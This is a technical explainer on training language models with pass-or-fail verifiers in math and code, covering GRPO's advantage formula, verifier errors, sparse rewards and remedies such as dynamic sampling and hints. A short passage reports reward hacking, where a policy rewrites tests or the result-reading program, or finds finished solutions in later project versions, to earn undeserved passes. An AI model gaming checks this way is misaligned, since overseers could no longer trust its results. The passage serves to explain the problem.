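# Reinforcement learning from pass-or-fail checks in math and code: verifier errors and sparse rewards

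## How a pass-or-fail check becomes a training update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to a math or programming problem, and the program marks each one pass or fail. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make the passing responses more probable and the failing ones less probable. Because the model learns from its own attempts, nobody has to write worked solutions for it to copy.

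In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, the model being trained is called the policy. For any problem, it assigns some probability to every possible response, where a response is a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one after another). One sampled response is a rollout, and all the rollouts for the same problem form a group. The verifier is whatever determines whether a response passes or fails. Its reward, usually 1 or 0, is called a terminal reward because it comes once, after the last token, and covers the whole response.

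### One training step

DeepSeek, whose 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* popularized the method, trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 updates. Each update used 32 problems with 16 sampled rollouts per problem, or 512 rollouts in total. A rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long (later 65,536), but each received only two scores, one for correctness and one for following the required format.

For math, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook by Lambert, uses the example question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The response lists the primes, adds them step by step and puts its final answer, 77, inside a "boxed" command, a convention from mathematical typesetting. A text-search pattern extracts the contents of the box. The verifier then normalizes the answer, rewriting it in a standard form so that, for instance, 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same, and compares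 it with the answer key. If both are 77, the reward is 1. The verifier doesn't check the working, so a response that listed the primes wrongly and reached 77 by luck would also get a 1.

Code needs a different check, because many different programs can be correct. Lambert's example asks for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The verifier runs the submitted program on three inputs and checks that it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. Usually the program must pass every test to earn the reward, though some setups give partial credit for the share of tests passed. A program that stored those three values in a table and returned wrong answers for every other input would also pass. Lambert's sample solution calls itself twice at each step, so it would not finish in a reasonable time for n = 100, but this counts as a failure only if someone wrote a test for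 it.

The rewards now have to become a change in the weights. The basic tool is the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to move the weights so that the expected reward rises:

∇(expected reward) = E[ r · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is the problem, y is a sampled response, r is its reward, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y. E is an average over sampled responses, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that most increases the log-probability of y. Because the model writes one token at a time, log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in y, each given the tokens before it. Making a response more probable therefore means making its tokens more probable.

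With raw rewards of 1 and 0, only the passing responses would push on the weights. In practice one first subtracts a baseline from the reward. As Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, explain, a suitable baseline leaves the average direction unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. It also turns the reward into a comparison: responses that beat the baseline push their own probability up, and those below it push theirs down. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and uses the average reward of the group. For rollout i in a group of n, the advantage is

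Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage takes the place of r in the policy gradient.

GRPO then restrains the policy in two ways. Clipping compares each token's new probability with its probability at sampling time and gives no further credit once the ratio passes a limit. With a limit of 1.2, a token in a passing response that was sampled at probability 0.10 earns no further credit for rising above 0.12 before the next rollouts. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probability distributions. The penalty's weight varies widely between setups. DeepSeek used 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 in R1-Zero, and *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) set it to zero.

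Every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the verdict shows whether a response succeeded but not where it went wrong. If a long solution is sound until a slip in the last line, the update pushes down the sound part as well, and if a solution passes after a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour. The hope is that this averages out, since a step that appears more often in passes than in failures gains on balance. This scheme, used in GRPO, holds up well against PPO, which tries to give each token its own credit. Wang and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters both ways and averaged its accuracy over five math benchmarks. PPO ended at 44.1%, slightly below the untrained starting model's 45.0%, while GRPO reached 47.1%. On a model of 7 billion parameters the gap was only one point, with PPO at 56.4%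 and GRPO at 57.4%, so these results don't support strong conclusions about larger models.

### The two values of the advantage

When rewards are only ever 1 or 0, the GRPO formula collapses into something very simple. Let p be the group's pass rate, the share of its rollouts that pass. The mean reward is then p. A share p of the rewards lies 1 − p above the mean and a share 1 − p lies p below it, so the variance is

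p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Putting r = 1 and r = 0 into the formula gives the only two values that the advantage can take:

for a pass, (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

for a fail, −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

If one attempt in a group of eight passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the pass gets 0.875/0.33, or +2.65, and each of the seven fails gets −0.38. If four attempts pass, each pass gets +1 and each fail gets −1.

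| Passes in a group of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success or a rare failure thus gets a large individual weight in the update. But Li and colleagues show that the group's total contribution to the objective equals √(p(1 − p)) times the gap between how far the update has raised the probability of passing responses and how far it has raised that of failing ones. Here p is the fraction of responses that pass, so the factor is 0.5 with four passes out of eight and 0.33 with one. It is zero when all eight pass or all eight fail, and the model then learns nothing from the group.

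The calculation treats every verdict as correct. If the only pass in a group of eight is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, it gets +2.65, the same as a rare correct answer to a hard problem would get. If seven rollouts pass and the verifier wrongly rejects the eighth, that correct response gets −2.65. In both cases, the isolated mistake carries the largest weight in its group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under idealized conditions, GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the reference model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that this analysis holds for any reward of 1 or 0. "Success" in the proof therefore means acceptance by the verifier, including when the verifier is wrong.

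The pass rate of one group is only a rough estimate of how often the policy solves the problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response is correct with probability q, independently of the others, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A policy that solves a problem one time in eight has a pass@1 of 12.5% and a pass@8 of about 66%, so roughly a third of its groups of eight will contain no correct response.

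Researchers also use pass@k to study what training has changed. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the majority answer among samples correct more often but did not improve pass@k. DeepSeek took this to mean that training had made correct answers more frequent without giving the model new abilities. It also suspected that its setup may have contributed, because it drew problems from an earlier training stage and used plain sampling. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the method can do in general.

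### Where the method came from

Researchers were training language models on whether their answers were right before the name RLVR existed. Lambert traces the practice to methods such as STaR and TRICE, which in 2022 and 2023 used known answers to improve a model's written reasoning. DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO in February 2024, but it scored responses with a learned reward model, a neural network, instead of the direct check used in RLVR. That network was trained on rule-based judgments of correctness.

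*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) but replaced the reward model, which imitates people's preferences between responses, with a verification function. Training used PPO, a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and about 30,000 prompts covering school math, competition math and instructions with checkable constraints. The gains were modest for the 8-billion-parameter model, which went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. Lambert recalls that the group first planned to call the rewards "ground truth", but changed the name because code and instruction-following often have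 a usable check without having one true answer.

The large gains came from training at larger scale. OpenAI trained o1, released in preview in September 2024, on math and coding problems with verifiable answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek combined GRPO with rule-based checks to train R1-Zero from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on human-written solutions. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

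DeepSeek kept neural reward models away from reasoning tasks mainly because of reward hacking, which means gaining reward by satisfying the scorer without doing the intended task. It had seen this happen with such models in large-scale training, and retraining them took extra computing power and complicated the pipeline. A program that compares two numbers needs almost no computing power and no human ratings. Lambert and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly. When they added reward-model scores to the check, results on GSM8K were worse than with the check alone, and averages across benchmarks became noisier. DeepSeek still used reward models to train R1 for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no program can decide what is right. It used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it had found that longer exposure could lead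 to hacking.

By 2026 the method was standard, and according to Gupta and Joshi it underpins most open reasoning models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline in which GRPO trains separate specialist models, and a single final model then learns to match more than ten of them. Rule-based verifiers and test cases cover the tasks that are easy to check, and a language model judges the rest against written criteria. The leading companies keep their pipelines mostly secret, so the best evidence about them is indirect. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build training tasks. Math and code tasks had come first and were still the most plentiful, while office work such as spreadsheets and expense reports was growing quickly. These people consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as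 the most important quality of a good task, so replacing the reward model with an automatic grader had not eliminated the problem.

### Wrong verdicts

A verifier can accept a wrong response, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative.

| | Response is correct | Response is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts (reward 1) | True positive | False positive |
| Verifier rejects (reward 0) | False negative | True negative |

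The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. (Subtracting both from 1 gives Youden's index, J.) Because these rates have different denominators, a verifier with low error rates can still accept more wrong responses than correct ones when most responses are wrong. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 responses to very hard problems and only 10 are correct. A verifier with a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 10% will accept about 20 of the 990 wrong responses and 9 of the 10 correct ones, so around two thirds of the responses that the update reinforces will be wrong.

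"Correct" here means whatever the designer intended to reward, and the true reward is what a perfect verifier of that intention would give. In most math training, the designer intends to reward only a right final answer. Gupta and Joshi note that this is a choice. If the designer wants valid reasoning, the response that reached 77 by luck is a false positive, even though the verifier compared its answer with the key correctly.

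Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter the loop, and the two examples from Lambert's textbook can illustrate the first three. First, the answer key may be wrong. If it contained 58, the sum of the primes up to 17, instead of 77, every correct response would fail and every response that left out 19 would pass. Second, extraction may go wrong, as when a response boxes an intermediate 58 before the final 77 and the search pattern takes the first box. Third, the check itself may give the wrong result, as when a comparison of raw text rejects "77.0" or the three Fibonacci tests accept the lookup table.

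The last way a policy can earn an undeserved pass is through its access to the environment. If it works inside a live software project, running commands and editing files, it may be able to rewrite the tests or the program that reads their results. A researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed described a related trick, in which the model looks through later versions of the project and finds the finished solution. The tests stay intact, but passing them no longer shows that the model solved anything. A mistyped answer key exists regardless of what the policy does, whereas tampering must first occur in a rollout. Once tampering earns a reward of 1, GRPO reinforces it like any other pass.

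## Why rare successes slow or stop learning

Even with a perfect verifier, learning can stall when correct responses are rare. In GRPO, a group's rewards have no effect on the weights if its responses all pass or all fail, because every reward then equals the group's mean and every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. A KL penalty may still pull the weights toward the reference model.

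For an all-pass group, this only wastes computation, because the policy can already solve the problem. An all-fail group is more serious, because the policy will be no more likely to solve the problem next time unless training on other problems happens to help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model is therefore least likely to learn from problems just beyond its ability.

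### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose that each response to a problem is correct with probability q, independently of the others. A group of n rollouts is all correct with probability qⁿ and all wrong with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of a mixed group is

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for groups of eight. The last column gives the average of √(p(1 − p)) over all groups, counting uniform groups as zero. This factor scales a group's total contribution to the objective.

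| Success rate q | Chance of a mixed group | Average factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.46 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.12 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.026 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.0026 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, only about one group in 125 is mixed, or one per 1,000 rollouts. Using groups of 16, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, only raises the chance that a group is mixed from 0.8% to 1.6%. The policy learns fastest from problems it solves about half the time, because nearly all their groups are mixed and the factor is largest when passes and fails are evenly split. The formula is symmetric, so a problem with a 99% success rate gives as little signal as one with a 1% success rate.

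These figures apply to single problems and can mislead when applied to an average success rate. A policy that always solves 5% of its problems and never solves the rest averages 5% but produces no mixed groups. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) also consider the independence assumption optimistic, because rollouts from the same policy tend to fail in similar ways.

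Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the MATH problems and tracked its progress at five levels of difficulty. The model soon mastered the easy questions, which then stopped contributing to the update. It improved slowly on the hard ones, and some errors persisted. It also became almost fully confident in both its right and wrong responses, as measured by their token probabilities. Clipping slows learning further because it limits how much the policy can gain from each success. Some pipelines discard groups of responses that all receive the same reward, which saves computation but doesn't help the model find a correct response when every attempt fails.

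### One verdict for thousands of tokens

Even when a hard problem yields a success, the update doesn't single out the steps that mattered, because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. For example, a proper solution might require a particular substitution, and a group might contain one pass (with an advantage of +2.65) and seven fails (−0.38 each). If the substitution appears in the pass and in two of the fails, its advantages add up to about +1.9. If it appears only in three of the fails, and the pass was a lucky guess, they add up to about −1.1, and the update makes the useful step less likely. These errors average out only over many groups that contain both passes and fails, and a problem with rare successes produces few such groups.

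PPO's second network, the critic, is meant to help here by making a new prediction of the reward after each token. In their work on SPPO, Wang and colleagues plotted these predictions and found that they differed between correct and incorrect responses only near the end. In correct responses the prediction rose late and left the last tokens almost no advantage, while in incorrect ones it did not drop at the faulty steps in the middle. Credit depended more on a token's position than on what it contributed. Process rewards, which score intermediate steps, are a more direct remedy, but they need a reliable judge of those steps.

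### Lucky answers

A guess that happens to be right gets as much credit as a careful solution. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, call the part of the update that comes from such guesses the "spurious advantage". They split the success rate into two parts:

q = s + (1 − s)g

Here s is the chance of reaching the answer by reasoning, and g is the chance of reaching it some other way. With four answer options, g is about 1/4. A policy that reaches the answer by reasoning 5% of the time is then right about 29% of the time, and roughly five in six of its correct answers are guesses. In a group of 16, a lone correct rollout has an advantage of √15, or 3.87, regardless of how it reached the answer.

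Problems without answer options can be guessable too. Wang, Basu and colleagues sorted 7,399 MATH training problems by the form of their answers and classed 55.95% as having a limited set of possible answers. That category is broad. In 24% of the problems the answer is a whole number between −10 and 10, which a random guess hits one time in 21, but in another 23% the range runs from −100 to 100 and the odds are about one in 200. A policy that always answered "2" would solve 2.69% of the set. (The paper also gives 20.6% as the accuracy of picking at random among the ten most common answers. That is impossible, since ten answers at 20.6% each would add up to more than 100%. The figure is presumably the share of problems that the ten answers cover between them.)

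Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every pass the same advantage c and every fail −c times the ratio of passes to fails. The advantages still sum to zero, but a rare pass no longer counts for more than a common one. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, SignBalance raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks from GRPO's 34.2% to 36.6%. Most of the gain came from tests with a small set of possible answers, such as SAT-Math, which rose from 65.6% to 71.9%. All the SAT-Math scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test has 64 questions and the gain was only four of them. Accuracy on MATH-500, which has open-ended answers, fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. On a model with 3 billion parameters, the average gain shrank to one point and the loss on MATH-500 disappeared. These results fit the idea that GRPO overweights lucky guesses, but Wang, Basu and colleagues did not measure whether the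 reasoning itself improved.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

Lucky guesses do less harm if sound reasoning still gains on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that it does, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Let a be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, b the chance after unsound reasoning, and c the share of responses that reason soundly. The pass rate is then p = ca + (1 − c)b, and in a large group the average advantages are

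for sound reasoning, (1 − c)(a − b) / √(p(1 − p))

for unsound reasoning, −c(a − b) / √(p(1 − p))

If sound responses pass 90% of the time (a), unsound ones pass 10% of the time (b), and 5% of responses are sound (c), the pass rate is 14%, and about two thirds of the passes rest on unsound reasoning. But sound responses get an average advantage of +2.2 and unsound ones −0.1, because most unsound responses fail. The proof covers only the training problems, and its assumption fails when a mistaken belief reliably produces right answers. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) warns that training a weak starting model may settle on wrong intermediate steps if correct ones seldom lead to a correct final answer.

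Wen and colleagues tested the prediction by repeating the training recipe of DAPO, an open project that trained Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model) on about 17,000 math problems. They used a smaller language model to judge the reasoning. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose during training. After 400 steps, the policy answered most training problems correctly nearly every time, but on the median such problem, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. By then, every answer in these problems' groups passed and the advantages were zero, so further training on them could not remove the remaining flaws.

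Results on puzzles are less encouraging. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks. They measured the causal importance of its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at successive points and checking how much the probability of the final answer changed. They measured sufficiency by testing whether another model inferred the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and question together. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

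Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of these puzzles without its written reasoning, so they trained it again to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the immediate answers were about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning was better by 18 points. This fits the theory of Wen and colleagues. If a model answers equally well whatever it writes beforehand, a and b are equal and the reward doesn't favor better reasoning. In competition math, by contrast, a model can rarely find the answer without working it out.

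*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a similar gap on tasks that combine images and text. RLVR made more answers correct, but the share that were both correct and consistent with their reasoning stayed at 47.4%. A reward that also ranked the reasoning of correct responses raised that share to 54.7%.

### More negative updates than positive ones

Rare successes also affect how many rollouts the update pushes up and how many it pushes down. A rollout has a positive advantage if it passes and at least one of the other n − 1 rollouts fails. It has a negative advantage if it fails and at least one of the others passes. The probabilities are therefore

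positive: q(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

negative: (1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹)

In mixed groups of eight, which contain both passes and fails, positive and negative rollouts are equally common at a success rate of 50%. At 5% there are 5.7 negative rollouts for every positive one, and at 1% there are 6.7. As successes become rarer, the ratio approaches its limit of seven, because almost every mixed group then has one pass and seven fails.

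*HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026), which gives this derivation, argues that the many negative updates can outweigh the few positive ones and suppress partly useful reasoning. The larger number of negative updates does not establish this by itself, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. A single pass at +2.65 balances seven fails at −0.38. But response length can upset this balance. GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so tokens in a short correct response get more weight than tokens in a long wrong one.

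Hysteretic policy optimization (HPO) divides by the average length instead and multiplies negative advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. An adaptive version sets the weight to the ratio of positive to negative rollouts in the batch, with a minimum of 0.4 in the experiments. Sana and colleagues tested HPO on TeleLogs, a task of diagnosing faults in 5G networks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GRPO reached a reward of 0.73 and adaptive HPO reached 0.84. Reducing the negative updates helped on this task, since a fixed weight of 0.6 gave 0.83 and a weight of 1 gave 0.72. Removing the negative updates gave 0.71, and the responses shrank to an average of 16 tokens.

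The gains were less consistent on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After 1,000 training steps on four-number puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.58 with GRPO and 0.65 with HPO, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.58 with both. HPO seems useful early in training on hard problems, but it doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails, because the advantages are then zero whatever their weight.

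### New abilities or more frequent old ones

If a policy can learn only from successes it already produces, RLVR may make existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after RLVR on math, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The starting models could also plausibly have written the trained models' solutions.

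Guessing is a serious problem for this test. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the correct one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues manually checked the starting model's solutions to the problems it solved least often. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and five of six AIME problems. This is evidence that the model wasn't only guessing, though six problems is a small sample.

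Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. By ordinary pass@k, the starting model again caught up with the DAPO model. By the stricter measure, the DAPO model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The DAPO model showed no gain on Minerva and little on easier sets. A language model judged the reasoning, and Wen and colleagues checked only some of its judgments by hand. Their code results don't require such judgments, since guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. On code, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its starting model at large k on most versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

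RLVR narrows the range of solutions a policy tries. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured this on Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO and took 320 samples for each of 150 problems. Coverage in the table is the share of all valid solutions that appeared in those samples.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
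|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Part of the early rise came from the model learning the required format, since fewer than 3% of the untrained model's outputs were in a valid form. After step 50, pass@1 rose while pass@256 and coverage fell. Most of this decline occurred at the first arithmetic step. Zhou and Li tested solutions that the trained model rarely started by supplying the first number and operation. The model's rate of completing that kind of solution rose from 1.8% to 21.2%, which shows that it could still carry out many of them once started.

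Whether a solution counts as new also depends on how many attempts the starting model gets. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates abilities by strengthening small skills the model already has and then chaining them together. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. Measured by pass@k with a large enough k, the starting model could already solve the problem, but for someone who needs an answer in one attempt, the ability is new.

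Longer training does appear to improve more than formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a short run mainly taught a model to format its answers. Another 2,000 training steps from the apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when scoring was lenient about format. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a theory that would explain such a delay. In this theory, the policy first concentrates on solutions that already earn rewards and loses variety, and only later strengthens better solutions that began with low probability. According to *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), the training effort needed to extend a model's reasoning grows as a power of the number of reasoning steps. Each doubling of the reasoning steps therefore multiplies the effort by a constant factor, which demands much more training but implies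 no fixed ceiling.

Training for more steps is not always enough to keep scores rising. *BroRL* (2025) continued a long run that had stopped improving. With 16 rollouts per problem, scores stagnated and then declined. With 512, they kept rising, although the final math score was less than one point above the best reached with 16. Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare success. At a success rate of 0.1%, 40% of groups of 512 contain both successes and failures.

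Cai and colleagues compared ordinary RLVR with a version that added a few worked solutions from a teacher model, using five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The other version had three rounds, each of which began with the teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of the policy's ability and then applied GRPO to problems in a suitable range of difficulty. It raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, so these models could learn to solve more problems once training gave them successful examples that their own sampling had rarely or never produced.

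## Ways to get more signal from hard problems

When correct responses are rare, some methods keep the pass-or-fail reward but pick different problems, sample more responses or give the policy a hint, so that more groups contain both passes and fails. Other methods change the reward so that failed responses get different scores. This produces an update even when every response fails, but the update then favors something other than correctness.

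### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 16 responses per problem and discards any group in which all the responses passed or all failed, since those groups carry no signal. It then draws more problems until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Plain GRPO leaves the uniform groups in the batch, so fewer problems contribute to each update and the update is noisier.

The table shows how accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose as they added five changes to GRPO one after another.

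| Training setup | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + leave truncated responses out of the update | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, eight points, but it was added last, and its effect might differ without the other four changes. It also requires extra rollouts. If a third of groups contain both passes and failures, the system must sample about three groups for each one it keeps. *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed, because the longest responses determine sampling time and the policy needed fewer updates.

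This does little for the hardest problems, because every attempt fails in nearly all their groups, and the system discards those groups. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) made this criticism in *Reinforce-Ada* and found a much smaller benefit. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DAPO averaged 45.9% on four sets of math problems, against 45.3% for GRPO with groups of four.

### Choosing problems by difficulty

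Guessing in advance which problems will produce mixed groups takes less compute. *sGPO* (2026) tries every problem eight times before training and drops those with a success rate above 75%. It also sets aside the problems that were never solved, but mixes a sample of them into every phase of training. Eight attempts are a rough test, since a problem with a 5% success rate fails all eight about two thirds of the time.

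Such estimates go out of date as the policy improves. Retesting every candidate is accurate but, as *Beyond Normalization* (2026) points out, requires many more rollouts. Some methods instead predict each problem's success rate from its own past results. According to *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026), these predictions lag behind the policy and don't use results on similar problems. They also require past results on each problem, so *ThinkPrior* (2026) starts from outside evidence of difficulty and adds the policy's own results later.

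The choice of problems can matter a great deal. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, had failed in all 128 attempts at each. Many were probably very hard for the model rather than impossible, because a problem with a 0.5% success rate fails 128 times in a row about half the time. They trained the model on these problems alone or together with easier ones, with and without hints. The table gives pass@1 after training. Before training, it was 0.6% on the hard problems and 48.1% on the 2025 AIME.

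| Training problems | Hard, no hints | Hard, hints | AIME, no hints | AIME, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% | 49.6% | 53.1% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 61.9% | 62.0% |

Without hints, adding easy problems improved the AIME score but nearly eliminated progress on the hard problems. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", in which updates for problems that already earn rewards hold back learning on the rest. Some of the decline may reflect the smaller share of hard problems in training. But in a test that paired one hard problem with one easy one, the easy problem also slowed learning on the hard one, and slowed it more when the two were unrelated. Filtering out easy problems therefore makes sense when the aim is to solve very hard ones, but it could lower scores on problems of medium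 difficulty.

### More attempts at each problem

Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare success, but they help only on some problems. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) compared groups of 4, 8 and 16 on easy, medium and hard training sets. Larger groups raised pass@256 after training on hard problems and lowered it after training on easy ones. Repeated successes on an easy problem add little and reinforce the solutions the policy already prefers.

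This suggests spending extra attempts only where successes are rare. Xiong and colleagues sample each problem in rounds until they have enough correct and incorrect responses, up to 32, and then use four of the responses for the update. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 47.6%, about the same as GRPO with groups of 16 (47.3%) and above groups of four (45.3%). Each update took 290 seconds, compared with 102 for groups of four. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the time rose from 236 to 375 seconds and the score from 53.3% to 54.6%. Much of the delay comes from waiting for the slowest response in each round, which better software could reduce.

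However, the training set contained no problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, 32 attempts would include a correct response only about 3% of the time.

Resampling has also helped with formal proofs, which the policy writes in Lean so that a program can check them. When every proof in a problem's group fails, *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) samples the problem again until a proof succeeds or a set number of rounds is reached. The paper tested this on an 8-billion-parameter prover that, before this training, solved 25 of the 644 university-level problems in PutnamBench. Training with ordinary GRPO raised this to 27, and training with resampling raised it to 36.

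### Hints and partial solutions

When a model fails a problem even after hundreds of attempts, a hint may help it succeed. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues take a human-written solution and find the shortest opening section from which the starting model gets the right answer at least once. They add this section to the problem and tell the policy to continue from it. They train on equal numbers of hard problems with and without the hint. The method requires a written solution for every hard problem and some sampling beforehand to choose the hint's length.

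As the table shows, hints helped most when training included many easy problems, raising pass@1 on the hard training problems from 2.2% to 14.0%. In the same comparison, the gains on new problems were smaller, at 0.1 points on the 2025 AIME and 3.4 on the harder HMMT, another high-school competition. When the model was instead fine-tuned on the full human solutions, it solved 2.0% of the hard problems and its AIME score fell sharply to 33.9%.

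Qu and colleagues think practice with hints helps the policy solve problems without them because it often restates the hinted steps in its own words, and so learns to reach them from the problem alone. To test this, they told the policy not to restate any part of the hint. It then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them, as their explanation predicts.

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, argue that this transfer is unreliable because the update makes a response more likely given the problem and the hint, while users will supply only the problem. They therefore weight each token by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. If the success rate is p without the hint and h with it, an exact correction for whole responses multiplies the weight of successes by p/h on average, and the weight of failures by (1 − p)/(1 − h). With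 p = 1% and h = 50%, the average weight of successes falls to 2% of its original value, and that of failures nearly doubles.

Averaged over many samples, an exact correction gives the same policy gradient as training without hints, so it can only make the estimate of that gradient less noisy. If the policy could never solve the problem alone, the gradient would still be zero. Agrawal and colleagues correct token by token and clip the result, so their method only approximates an exact correction.

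They trained models on 595 MATH problems that the starting 7-billion-parameter model had failed 64 times each. The table gives average pass@1 on three other sets of math problems. BREAD and PrefixRL are earlier methods that use partial solutions without a correction.

| Method | 7B model | 3B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8% | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| POPE | 30.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| BREAD | 29.5% | 22.7% | 17.5% |
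| PrefixRL | 28.4% | 23.4% | 16.4% |
| Corrected hints | 31.7% | 25.2% | 19.4% |

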